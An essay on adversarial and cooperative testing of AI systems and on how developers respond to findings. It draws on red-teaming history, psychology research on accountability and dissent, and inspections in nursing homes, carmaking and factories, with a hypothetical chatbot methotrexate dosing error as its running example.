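# Cooperative and adversarial testing of AI systems, and how developers respond

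## What makes a test adversarial or cooperative

AI developers test their systems before and after release, and so do outside researchers, hired specialists, government institutes and journalists. Some testers attack a system as a criminal or malicious user might, some work with the engineers to fix what they find, and some do both. It is an open question whether developers fix more problems when testers act as opponents or as colleagues. The question is hard to answer partly because people use "adversarial" to describe a tester's methods, bad feeling between tester and developer, and the news coverage that follows.

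### Basic terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of an AI system or of the organization operating it. An audit is a systematic examination of an organization's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, so that other people can trust that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets a standard. An audit only makes sense if somebody else relies on the result, whereas a developer can evaluate its own model and tell nobody.

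A red team looks for failures by acting as an attacker or hostile user would. The blue team defends or repairs the system, and often consists of its developers. In purple teaming, the two teams share information and work together to attack, fix and retest the system.

Unlike a benchmark, which puts the same questions to every model, a red team can adapt its attack to the system it is testing, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. But a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little time or access. People often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing what a model can do, according to CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, and there is no settled view of what it means to "break" a model.

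### From war games to chatbots

The colors come from the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organization, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s by having independent evaluators attack classified systems and report weaknesses that needed repair.

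Military red teams did not always play the enemy. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also counts devil's advocates and independent reviewers as red teams. One of its examples is a 1998 committee under Donald Rumsfeld that reviewed the same missile data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions about the threat. The Board considered the committee a red team, although it attacked nothing, because an institution had set it up to challenge the institution's own assumptions.

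AI developers adopted the term "red-teaming" but generally use it in a narrower sense that would exclude the 1998 committee's work. In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. When staff of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, returned a year later, they found that most people there used "AI red-teaming" as shorthand for prompting a language model to provoke bad output (CSET, 2024).

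Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object to this narrowing. They argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has shrunk to a search for flaws in finished models. They want red teams to work at seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, a question that can't be answered by prompting an existing chatbot. They also criticize red teaming that collects "gotcha" moments, and want red teams to work with developers, without blame, to find out what everyone involved did or failed to do that could cause harm in real use. They consider the exercise "performative" unless the organization tracks each finding, fixes it and checks that the fix causes no new problem.

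Majumdar and colleagues argue from experience in cybersecurity and from systems theory. They did not compare blameless teams with combative ones, and they concede that lessons from cybersecurity may not carry over to AI. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) also want AI testers to learn from cybersecurity, but their complaint that AI red teams do too little to imitate realistic attackers sounds almost opposite. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when a cybersecurity team agrees on targets and terms with the system's owner.

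Critics have accused AI red teaming of being too hostile and of not attacking hard enough. Both criticisms can be true, because a test can be hostile without attacking the system hard.

### Five meanings of "adversarial"

In its plainest sense, "adversarial" describes a test's method. The tester thinks like an attacker and looks for the worst the system will do, whereas an ordinary quality check confirms that the system does its job.

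The relationship between tester and developer is a separate matter that depends on who gains when a flaw is found. An adversarial framing treats the flaw as the tester's win and the developer's loss, while a cooperative framing gives both credit for finding and fixing it.

Tests also differ in their consequences. A finding may lead to a fine, a delayed release, an embarrassing article or nothing at all. The consequences can be severe even when the tester is friendly. For example, a company can lose a contract because of what an auditor found just by reading documents.

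How cooperative a test is also depends on how much information the developer and tester share. The tester may have only the public product, or may also see internal records and the model's inner workings. The tester can give the developer just one bad answer, or explain the method and everything that nearly worked.

Finally, it matters who pays for the test and who decides what to publish. Often the developer does both, which eases relations with the testers but gives outsiders a reason to doubt the result.

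Official definitions of red teaming combine an adversarial method with a cooperative relationship. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *red team* as a group that imitates an adversary's attack to improve the organization's security and show "what works for the defenders". It describes *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a search for flaws, often in collaboration with the developers. *Blue team* can mean either people who defend against mock attackers or reviewers who examine a network together with its owner, often before any red team arrives.

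The US Navy has run a test of this kind for decades. In the early 1970s it set up a program to find ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. The method was adversarial, but the team had access to the details of the submarine program, was free to criticize it, and could report directly to a senior official outside the submarine program's management who could order corrections. The Defense Science Board credits those principles, along with stable funding and competent people, for the testing program's long life. The board wrote of red and blue teams in general that "it is not a win or lose game", and that the blue team should come out with sharper skills or a sturdier solution.

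Cooperation can also go wrong. The Board lists red teams that the bureaucracy "captured", sometimes because members tried to guess what their sponsor wanted to hear. It also lists teams that had too little contact with the blue team and became just another outside critic. A red team needs enough distance to say unwelcome things while staying in close enough contact that someone can act on them. The Board did not present this as easy, and it judged the Defense Department's own record "mixed at best".

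### Three ways to respond

In a hypothetical case, a tester finds that a company's chatbot told a user with arthritis to take methotrexate every day. The amount was right for a single dose, but arthritis patients take this drug once a week, and taking it daily can kill. The chatbot had passed the company's medical test before release because the test checked amounts but not schedules.

The company may react defensively, protecting the product or its reputation by disputing the finding, hiding it or restricting the tester. For example, it might say that real patients don't phrase questions that way, suspend the tester's account, or leave medicine out of a new testing contract. Japanese naval planners reacted defensively in May 1942, in the war games before the battle of Midway. When the umpires ruled against the Japanese side, the presiding admiral set their rulings aside. Someone asked what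 the carrier force would do if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, but got a vague answer, and nobody prepared for it before it happened in the battle. Not every dispute is defensive, since testers make mistakes too. It helps to check whether the developer reran the test before rejecting the finding.

Checkbox patching means fixing the reported instance, or passing the required test, while leaving the cause in place. Here the company adds a rule for questions about methotrexate and closes the report within a day. The tester's question now gets a safe answer, but the chatbot still confuses daily and weekly schedules for other drugs.

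Safety learning is a change in design, training or procedure that also reduces failures nobody has reported. An observer would see better answers about drugs no tester had mentioned, and perhaps a pharmacist's questions in the next release test. Such a change is much harder to see from outside than a blocked question, and confirming it requires new test cases.

Some narrow fixes are reasonable, because many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known cure, as Sinha and colleagues note. Researchers have tried for over a decade to stop doctored images from fooling image classifiers, with little progress. A developer can still block the known attacks, add other layers of protection and keep looking for a cure, as the computer industry does with flaws built into processors. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording the class of flaw separately from each instance, which lets a developer mark one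 instance as fixed while still recording the class as unsolved.

In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, the organizational theorist Chris Argyris (1982) distinguishes single-loop from double-loop learning by comparing an organization to a thermostat set to 68 degrees. When the thermostat turns the heat on, it corrects an error under its existing orders, which is single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, the thermostat would question whether 68 is the right setting and revise the rule that produced the error. Argyris argued that most quality controls and audits serve only single-loop learning.

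Argyris's two loops do not line up exactly with checkbox patching and safety learning. If the chatbot company retrains its model on the schedules of all common drugs, that counts as safety learning because it reduces unreported failures, but the company has not questioned any policy. The double-loop response is to ask why a test that ignored schedules was good enough for release, or whether the chatbot should give doses at all. These questions are uncomfortable because someone approved that test. Argyris held that errors become much harder to identify and correct when a person or department will get into trouble over them. He described a newspaper whose senior managers competed with one another and hoped that a tighter financial system would calm things down. A year later, some errors were gone, but the harder ones were hidden inside the new system. His evidence comes from case studies of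 organizations in the 1970s, and he said that the research needed for practical recommendations did not yet exist.

### One wrong dose, four routes

Suppose the company learns of the methotrexate error in four ways. The tester types the same question each time, so the method stays fixed while the other four things change.

| Route | Who gains from the flaw | Likely consequence | What the tester shares | Who pays and who publishes |
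|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal contest | The red team scores a point and the product team loses one | A worse ranking or a smaller bonus | The winning question, after scoring | The company pays; nobody publishes |
| Joint session | Both teams get credit once the fix holds | More work before release | Every attempt, including near misses | The company pays; nobody publishes |
| Bounty report | The outside finder earns a fee | A payment and an entry in the repair queue | One example that the company can reproduce | The company pays; publication depends on the terms |
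| Newspaper | The reporter gets a story | Public anger, perhaps a regulator's letter | The exchange as printed | The newspaper does both |

In the contest, the product team's easiest move is to argue that the question was unfair. The red team does better by submitting six variations on one mistake than by explaining it, because an explanation would let the product team block all six before they score.

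The joint session removes both temptations. The engineer can look up how the release test handled schedules while the tester tries other weekly drugs, and the two may well find the cause that afternoon. But both will want to finish by the release date and stay on good terms. If the real problem is the manager who approved the test, no outsider will ask about it, and neither of them gains much by writing it down.

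A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid flaws. The company decides which flaws are valid, and it saves money by calling a report a duplicate or out of scope. Unless the terms pay for finding the cause, the finder is better off submitting one clean example than spending a month looking for it.

The newspaper story may be the worst case for learning, because the company wants that question blocked by evening and has its lawyers read every reply. But Argyris included errors that are threatening to reveal but more threatening to hide among those that organizations do manage to correct, and publicity can move an error into that group. For example, a safety manager who had asked for a pharmacist without success might get one the morning after the story runs.

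Incentives like these make some responses easier than others, but they don't determine how a company responds. Depending on how decent it is, a company could learn from all four routes or from none.

### Why comparisons are hard

Comparing how many findings developers repair after adversarial and cooperative testing would not reliably show which approach works better, because developers mostly choose who tests them from the inside and on what terms. Brundage and colleagues note that companies can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of such tests, usually under individual contracts that the public rarely sees. They also worry about companies shopping for favorable auditors. A company that invites testers into joint sessions probably already had managers who liked fixing problems, so if it repairs more, the sessions may have contributed little. Randomly assigning AI developers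 to an adversarial or a cooperative framing would remove this problem, but no study has done so.

Counting flaws also does little to show whether a test was adversarial or cooperative. Red-teaming results vary with the team's members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a contest finds ten flaws and a joint session finds three, the difference may simply be due to who took part.

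Developers often make repairs privately. Brundage and colleagues cite tests before release by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety issues that developers then addressed. This is fair evidence that invited testers can get problems fixed. But "addressed" could mean that a developer blocked a phrase or retrained the model, and nobody knows what the same developers would have done if they had learned of the issues from the press. Outsiders who repeat an old attack and see it fail also can't easily tell why. Developers change their models and the surrounding software all the time, so either a repair or an unrelated update may have stopped the attack.

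## How people respond when their work is attacked

For decades, psychologists have run experiments that assign students, and occasionally managers, to different kinds of critics and audiences. Most of these experiments were small, and none involved AI. The prospect of criticism led people to look for their own mistakes in some experiments and for reasons why they had made none in others. A company controls several of the conditions that affected which way people responded.

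### Answering to an audience

Psychologists define "accountability" as the expectation of having to justify one's beliefs or actions to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that it can reduce people's biases, make no difference or make them worse. People are most likely to question their own thinking if they learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves, if they don't know what the audience believes, and if the audience cares how they reached the decision and not only how it turned out. People who have already decided tend to focus on justifying their choice.

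*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes an experiment that produced both reactions. The researchers asked 325 people to write down their thoughts on four political issues, including the death penalty and university tuition. Some believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant, whose politics they either didn't know or knew to be liberal or conservative. Some people wrote their thoughts before marking their position on a rating scale, while others had to commit to a position first.

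Coders scored the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who only called the death penalty barbaric got a 1. Someone who thought some crimes deserved it but worried about executing an innocent person got a 3. Expecting to face a stranger with unknown views raised the average score from 1.56 to 2.05 among people who wrote before committing themselves, but lowered it from 1.64 to 1.39 among people who had already committed themselves. The published test statistics imply differences of about 0.9 and 0.8 standard deviations, which are large for a psychology experiment, although every group's average stayed near the bottom of the scale.

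People became defensive only when they had committed to a position and expected to defend it to others. Those who thought they were anonymous wrote about as thoughtfully after choosing a position as before. Nervousness doesn't explain the result, because people who expected to defend their views felt more nervous whether they wrote before or after choosing. A tense meeting between a tester and an engineer is therefore poor evidence that the engineer has stopped listening.

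People who knew the listener's politics and had not yet committed to a position moved their stated opinions toward the listener's, which in a company would look like agreement.

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter on intelligence agencies, warns that judging people by how they reached a decision can turn rules about process into ritual, with analysts spending their energy on looking rigorous. But judging people only by results invites them to manipulate the results. At the food company H. J. Heinz, division managers got bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services they had not received. This made growth look steady and cost the company money.

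*Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017) describes a ten-month forecasting tournament that compared the two approaches. Forecasters held accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively. Those held accountable for both reasoning and accuracy made better predictions than those held accountable for reasoning alone. The second result qualifies the earlier advice to judge process, at least for people who repeat a task and find out whether they were right. AI developers are in that position when they release successive models, if someone tells them what went wrong with the last one.

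### Testing just before release

Suppose the company with the methotrexate problem brings in a red team a week before release. The product manager has already told the executives that the chatbot is safe, and they have given customers a release date. When the tester produces the dangerous answer, the manager is in much the same position as the people who had already marked their opinions on the scale. She also knows what her bosses want to hear, and they will judge her by whether the chatbot ships on time. Even if she is honest and good at her job, she may look for reasons to dismiss the answer.

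Pressure from superiors could make people more likely to stick with a failing approach. Tetlock and colleagues recount a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which people decided how much to invest in a failing policy. Participants were most likely to commit more resources when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a skeptical board. A board that threatens to fire a manager over a bad test result might therefore make her more stubborn, even if it wants her to be careful.

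In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. According to Tetlock, accountability helps only when people answer to an audience they respect, don't know that audience's views, and aren't pressed to justify what they have already said or done. Developers may respect whoever tests their system in the last week before release, but a test that late will usually put them under pressure to justify what they have already done.

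Before anyone trains the model, the company could instead decide which results would delay the release and tell the product team that a tester will ask how the team chose its own medical tests. The team wouldn't know the tester's questions, so it would have a reason to think of some itself, and somebody might notice in the second month that the medical test ignores schedules. This is a speculative inference from the experiments, because writing about tuition for five minutes is not much like building a chatbot for a year.

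Even with early notice, a company still needs a late test, because nobody can find out how the finished model behaves until it exists. But the company can choose who decides what to do about the result, and that probably shouldn't be the manager who promised the release date.

### When criticism becomes a threat

A finding that endangers someone's job or a company's survival may change how people make decisions as well as what they argue. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that individuals, groups and organizations respond to threats in a similar way. They take in less information, through fewer channels, and control moves to fewer people, higher up. Both changes push them toward whatever response they have practiced most.

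For example, a newspaper prints the methotrexate exchange and a hospital threatens to cancel its contract. By noon the chief executive, a lawyer and a press officer are deciding what to do. None of them knows how the release test works, and they don't call the engineer who does. They block the question because the company did that last time.

This would be checkbox patching without any bad faith. It might even be the right thing to do that afternoon, since a well-practiced response can work well against a familiar problem and the block protects the next patient who asks. But it becomes a problem if the narrow group then considers the matter closed, because the group never heard from the person who could have told it about the other weekly drugs.

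The theory is hard to prove, though examples of it are easier to find. Staw and colleagues based their argument on earlier studies, including experiments on individuals under stress, and collected no new data. More than forty years later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed later research in *Old Habits Die Hard* and still asked scholars to clarify which threats make people rigid and under what circumstances.

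Amabile and Conti (1999) studied a large technology firm before, during and after a round of job cuts. Conditions for creative work got worse during the cuts and recovered somewhat later. This gives the theory some support, but the study covers only one firm, and watching colleagues lose their jobs is much worse than receiving a bug report. The same bug report could also threaten the survival of a start-up with one product but be routine for a company with forty.

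### Why feedback sometimes makes people worse

Criticism can also backfire when nobody is facing a threat. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, combined 607 measurements of how feedback affected performance, based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, enough to move a median performer to about the 66th percentile of people who got no feedback. But in more than a third of cases, performance went down.

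The data don't support blaming the harm on bad news. In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi say they found no average difference between the effects of telling people about failure and telling them about success. Sampling error could not explain the variation in effects either.

Their own explanation is that feedback can direct people's attention to the details of a task, to how hard they are trying, or to themselves, and that it tends to help less as their attention moves from the task toward themselves. A tester could tell the chatbot's engineers that their medical test checks the amount of a drug but never the schedule, or that they nearly poisoned someone. Both may be true, but an engineer who hears the second may spend the next hour thinking about what kind of engineer he is instead of fixing the test.

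Kluger and DeNisi called this theory preliminary. They tested it by comparing studies that used different kinds of feedback, which is weaker than randomly assigning people to each kind, because the studies also differed in other ways. The evidence that the effects of feedback vary is stronger. A later review of workplace feedback by CEBMa, a center that promotes evidence-based management, cites several meta-analyses in which the effects vary widely.

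Being specific probably matters more for a tester than being gentle, because praising the developers' talent also draws their attention to themselves.

### When more reported errors are good news

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, joined a medical research project on drug errors in hospitals. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reported that, across eight nursing units, the detected error rate was higher where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager. Edmondson had expected units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer errors. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* (2003) describes one unit reporting errors ten times as often as another.

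Edmondson proposed that the detected error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. She thought willingness might matter more where errors have serious consequences. In the punitive units, according to Harvard Magazine, a nurse who had made an error said she was made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the more open units, managers discussed their own mistakes with staff. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers also ranked the units by openness, and this ranking closely matched the error rates.

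Eight units is a very small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them. Some of the open units may really have been more careless. The study is best read as a warning against treating the count as a measure of safety, not as proof that a high count means safe care.

Edmondson went on to study psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn, such as asking for feedback and discussing errors, and teams that did more of this performed better. Because Edmondson measured psychological safety and did not assign it, performance may also affect psychological safety, since it is easier to admit mistakes on a team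 that is doing well.

A chatbot might have 100 flaws that staff could notice, of which they report 10. A new manager starts thanking people for reports. A year later, the chatbot has only 60 such flaws, but staff report half of them. The number of reported flaws has tripled to 30, although the chatbot is safer. An executive who looks only at that number might think the chatbot has become worse and fire the manager.

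The number of reported flaws could also triple because the product got worse. To distinguish this from better reporting, the company needs a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak up, such as a fixed set of test questions that it runs every month. It could also plant harmless flaws and see how many of them staff report. If staff used to report two of twenty planted flaws and now report ten, the rise in the count probably reflects better reporting.

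### Does an official critic persuade anyone?

Members of a psychologically safe team may still agree with each other too much. Managers have long tried to prevent this by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the group's plan. Similarly, members of a red team attack the product because the company assigned them to.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways of making a strategic decision in a 1986 laboratory study. Some groups talked until they reached consensus. In others, half the group criticized the other half's plan (devil's advocacy). In the rest, half the group drew up a rival plan from opposite assumptions (dialectical inquiry). Both kinds of conflict led to better recommendations than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together. Lower acceptance is a problem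 if the group then has to carry out the decision.

Part of the benefit seems to come from using what individual members already know. *The Utilization of Individual Capabilities in Group Approaches to Strategic Decision-Making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using either form of conflict produced better recommendations than their average member would have, while consensus groups did not.

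It is less clear whether the critic should also propose an alternative. In the 1986 study, dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the reverse in 25 groups working on a planning task, although the groups with a devil's advocate took longer to produce their plans. A company can't tell from these experiments whether its red team should propose repairs or only find faults.

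Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, doubts that appointing a critic works as people hope. She describes two of her experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an article for Spirituality & Health. In the first, people deliberated by computer over how much money to award in a personal injury case. They believed they were in groups of four, but the experimenters had written the other members' messages in advance. Everyone favored a low award, but in some groups one member argued for a high one, using the same words whether it was presented as a sincere opinion or the experimenter had supposedly asked for a devil's advocate.

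Afterwards, people who had faced the sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favor of their own position. The latter seemed to have used the exercise to convince themselves that they had been right.

*Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether it would help if a devil's advocate believed the argument. Groups discussed a management problem with a scripted dissenter, who was presented either as sincere or as one of three kinds of devil's advocate. In one version, everyone knew that the devil's advocate held the view she was arguing, so she differed from a sincere dissenter only in having been asked to argue it. People still came up with more and better solutions after sincere dissent than after any of the three kinds of devil's advocacy. One reason, Nemeth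 suggests, is that nobody can persuade a person who is playing a part, so people stop engaging with the argument.

Nemeth extends the criticism to red teaming, which she calls a "pumped-up version of devil's advocate". Other experiments have found benefits from assigned critics. Roberto (2012) describes a study in which groups had to solve a murder mystery by combining clues held by different members. Groups with an assigned devil's advocate did much better than groups without one. Nemeth compared assigned critics with sincere ones, while Roberto and two colleagues compared an assigned critic with none, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. The tasks also differed. A devil's advocate who keeps asking questions may bring out facts that someone in the group already knows, even if nobody changes their mind about a matter of opinion.

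Genuine and contrived dissent can also work together. In *The Effects of Authentic and Contrived Dissent on Escalation of Commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three repeatedly decide how to divide money between two options. In some groups the members had preferred different options at the start, and in some the researchers appointed a devil's advocate. Groups that had both were less likely to keep backing a losing choice. If this holds for software teams, a red team should help most where some of the engineers already have doubts, because it gives them a chance to voice them.

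An AI red team has a large advantage over the devil's advocates in these experiments because it can show people a failure they can reproduce, instead of only making an argument. The chatbot's advice to take methotrexate every day is the same whether or not the tester is sincere. But the tester's role may matter again once everyone has seen that advice and the discussion turns to how often real patients would get it, what caused it and whether to delay the release. On those questions, the product team can discount her view because she is paid to raise concerns. A pharmacist on the product team who raises the same concerns without being asked may be harder to dismiss.

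De Dreu and Weingart (2003) combined studies of conflict in teams and found that disagreement about the work was associated with worse performance, much as personal conflict was, although many textbooks had recommended disagreement about the work. They note that disagreement before a discussion seems to improve decisions, but that the benefit quickly disappears as conflict intensifies. A larger meta-analysis by de Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) did not find the same strong link between disagreement about the work and worse performance. Performance was better where such disagreement did not come with personal conflict.

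Stanford GSB (2015) reports two studies that may help explain how a team keeps them apart. One involved 571 business students in 120 teams, and the other 41 existing teams. The researchers concluded that teams benefit when one person, or a small minority, sees a disagreement that the others have missed and raises it without confrontation. Most of this research is correlational, so teams may have argued more because they were already failing.

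### From small groups to companies

Almost all of this evidence concerns individuals or small groups. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the difference between her hospital units was "very much a local phenomenon" rather than an effect of organizational culture. She said it belonged to groups of perhaps four to twenty people and depended on particular doctors and nurse managers. Units in the same hospital can differ widely. An AI company could likewise have a safety team that welcomes bad news and a product team that suppresses it, and an outsider who has dealt with only one of them would misjudge the company.

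Professionals don't always behave like the students in laboratory studies. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information, and it raised their confidence whether or not they were right. An engineer who answers to a sales department might react to a red team's report in the same way.

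Among the groups studied, senior managers are the closest to the people who decide on a release. *Distinguishing the Effects of Functional and Dysfunctional Conflict on Strategic Decision Making* (1996) examined two samples of top management teams. Disagreement over the decision itself was associated with better decisions, while personal conflict was associated with worse ones and made managers less willing to accept the outcome. Researchers have seen similar results in small groups, which suggests that executives respond to conflict much as other people do. However, these managers were all taking part in the same decision.

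A tester's finding usually has to be accepted by more than one person before a company acts on it. The tester may convince an engineer quickly, but the engineer then has to convince a manager who has promised a date, and the manager has to convince an executive who has never met the tester. Each of them can soften the finding before passing it on, and each has more to lose than the last. None of these experiments examined how criticism moves up through a company, so they are better evidence of how the engineer will first react than of what the company will do.

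## What inspections in other industries show

Governments have inspected nursing homes, factories and chimneys for decades, so records show how whole organizations responded to criticism, not only the people who first heard it. In a few cases, a lottery decided which organizations an inspector visited, so those visited can be compared fairly with those that were not. More often, the two groups already differed before the inspections, and that difference may explain what they did next.

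### Respect and contempt in nursing homes

In 1987 the Australian government took over nursing home inspection from the states and introduced 31 standards for areas such as health care, privacy and safety. At least two inspectors, one of them a nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. They rated the home on every standard, discussed the ratings with staff and agreed on a plan to correct any problems.

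In *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite sorted the inspection teams by their attitudes toward homes that broke the rules. Some teams believed in condemning the failure while respecting the people responsible, which Braithwaite calls reintegrative shaming. Others were more stigmatizing, and others believed in tolerance and understanding. If these inspectors tested the chatbot that gave the fatal methotrexate advice, a respectful inspector might tell the engineers that their release test had missed a deadly mistake and that she trusted them to fix it. A stigmatizing inspector would call them reckless, and a tolerant one would say that every chatbot gets things wrong.

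Nursing homes visited by inspection teams that criticized respectfully complied significantly better at the next inspection. Compliance fell by about the same amount in homes visited by stigmatizing teams, and homes visited by tolerant teams were in between. This suggests that testers need to do more than be nice.

The study measured inspectors' attitudes, as Harris (2006) notes in *Reintegrative Shaming, Shame, and Criminal Justice*, so it can't show how they behaved inside a home. The teams weren't assigned at random, and Braithwaite was testing his own theory. Respectful disapproval made no difference where the team had no link with the home. Harris still considered the study probably the strongest support for the theory, because research on individuals had given mixed results. In one telephone survey, adults who had experienced more stigmatizing treatment said they were more likely to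 break the law, but those who had experienced more respectful disapproval did not say they were less likely to.

Fair treatment may matter too, though the evidence is thin. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, compared two inspections of 341 nursing homes, mostly 18 to 20 months apart. They asked the directors of nursing, who ran the homes, whether inspectors had been consistent, impartial and respectful of their rights, and whether mistakes were easy to correct. None of these predicted better compliance. Homes did improve more if their directors felt they had some influence over the process. But the researchers asked about this after the second inspection, so directors whose homes had just done well may have remembered the inspectors as better listeners.

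For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 directors of Australian nursing homes. Directors who expected inspectors to detect violations tended to comply somewhat better, but how likely or severe they thought the punishment would be made no difference. Australia rarely punished nursing homes at the time, so the study provides little evidence about how a serious penalty would affect compliance.

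### Improvement on paper

Many directors welcomed the new inspections. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) reports that 70 percent of 405 directors said the first inspection had made them more motivated to improve care, and only 3 percent said it had discouraged them. Nearly three quarters said it had led them to rethink management practices, but only 43 percent said they had got good ideas about care directly from the inspectors. The inspections seem to have worked mainly by getting directors to look for problems themselves. However, these are the directors' own accounts, and they had reasons to sound keen because the government inspects them.

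The same book uses the term "ritualism" for cases where an organization follows the required procedure but forgets its purpose. Checkbox patching is one form of this. After an earlier inspection, a nursing home in a large US city had to add goals to its residents' care plans, and one of the goals it wrote was that a resident would smoke in the room only three days a week. Staff had no training in resuscitation, and the visitors saw a rat. The inspectors thought the home should probably close, but they took only weak action because a lawyer for a nursing home had recently given them a hard time in another case.

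Australian nursing homes later had to show that they were continuously improving. One director kept two lists of improvements in a notebook, one in the front and one in the back to save for the next visit. Many homes listed routine repairs, such as fixing a loose handrail, without asking why maintenance problems kept recurring. Inspectors could be just as ritualistic. They had once rated 94 percent of homes as meeting the standard on pain, while paying less attention than American inspectors to whether residents were in pain.

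A visit in 2005 went better. An inspector noticed an old dressing curling at the edges, and the resident told her that no nurse had checked the wound. The acting director of nursing knew nothing about it. The inspector looked up the records of two other residents with wounds, one of whom had recently died, rather than just asking for a new dressing. She found that nobody had properly followed up on those wounds either. The acting director told her to "eat it" and disappeared for an hour, and the managers insisted that the home had only made mistakes in its paperwork. The inspector stayed calm, collected more evidence and concluded that the home had no working system for monitoring wounds.

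The inspector had found a cause that would affect residents she had never met. She hadn't insulted anyone, but the managers were still defensive. She also expected that her superiors might side with the home, which gives an inspector good reason to settle for a new dressing instead of pursuing the cause.

### Forced and voluntary recalls

A carmaker may recall a defective model voluntarily or because the government requires it. Some theories predict that companies learn more from voluntary recalls, because they are more committed and examine the problem more closely, while an order makes them defensive. Others predict that an order prompts a complacent company to search thoroughly.

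Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, tested these ideas on recalls by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States between 1966 and 1999. Voluntary recalls did more than forced ones to reduce the number of forced recalls a company had later. Haunschild and Rhee attributed this at least partly to shallower learning after forced recalls.

The main difficulty is that companies choose whether to recall cars voluntarily. A carmaker with good engineers will probably find its defects before the government does and also have fewer defects later, so good engineering may explain both. A company could also reduce its forced recalls without making its cars any safer, by learning to announce recalls before the government steps in. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls* describes the findings of later research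 on companies' experience with recalls as mixed.

A voluntary recall may still be a response to outside pressure, such as news coverage. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, found that news coverage affected voluntary recalls for severe problems, but not involuntary recalls.

### Helping factories instead of policing them

Large clothing brands pay for audits of the factories that make their products. The auditor usually checks the factory against the brand's code of conduct, and a factory that fails may lose its orders. Locke, Amengual and Mangla (2009), in *Virtue out of Necessity*, studied a major global apparel company and its suppliers. They argue that such programs have brought only modest and uneven improvements in working conditions.

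They also describe a more cooperative approach, which they say many factories already used and which had led to lasting improvements. Auditors and managers look for the root causes of violations together, share information and pass on what has worked elsewhere. For example, if an auditor finds illegal overtime and only records a violation, the manager might respond by hiding the time sheets. If they discuss the cause instead, they may discover that the brand keeps changing its designs a week before shipping. The auditor can then raise the problem with the brand, since threatening the factory would not fix it. Similarly, a tester at an AI company may find that the engineers skipped a test because an executive moved the release date.

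The evidence comes from a detailed study of one company and its suppliers, and nobody assigned factories to helpful or threatening auditors. Auditors may have offered more help to managers who already wanted to improve. Those managers also knew that the brand could switch to other suppliers, so the cooperation was backed by a threat. Distelhorst and Locke's *Does Compliance Pay* cites several studies in which major violations persisted at factories under private codes. This is fair evidence that the usual audits often fail, but it doesn't show that helpful ones would have succeeded in the same factories.

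### What pressure can do

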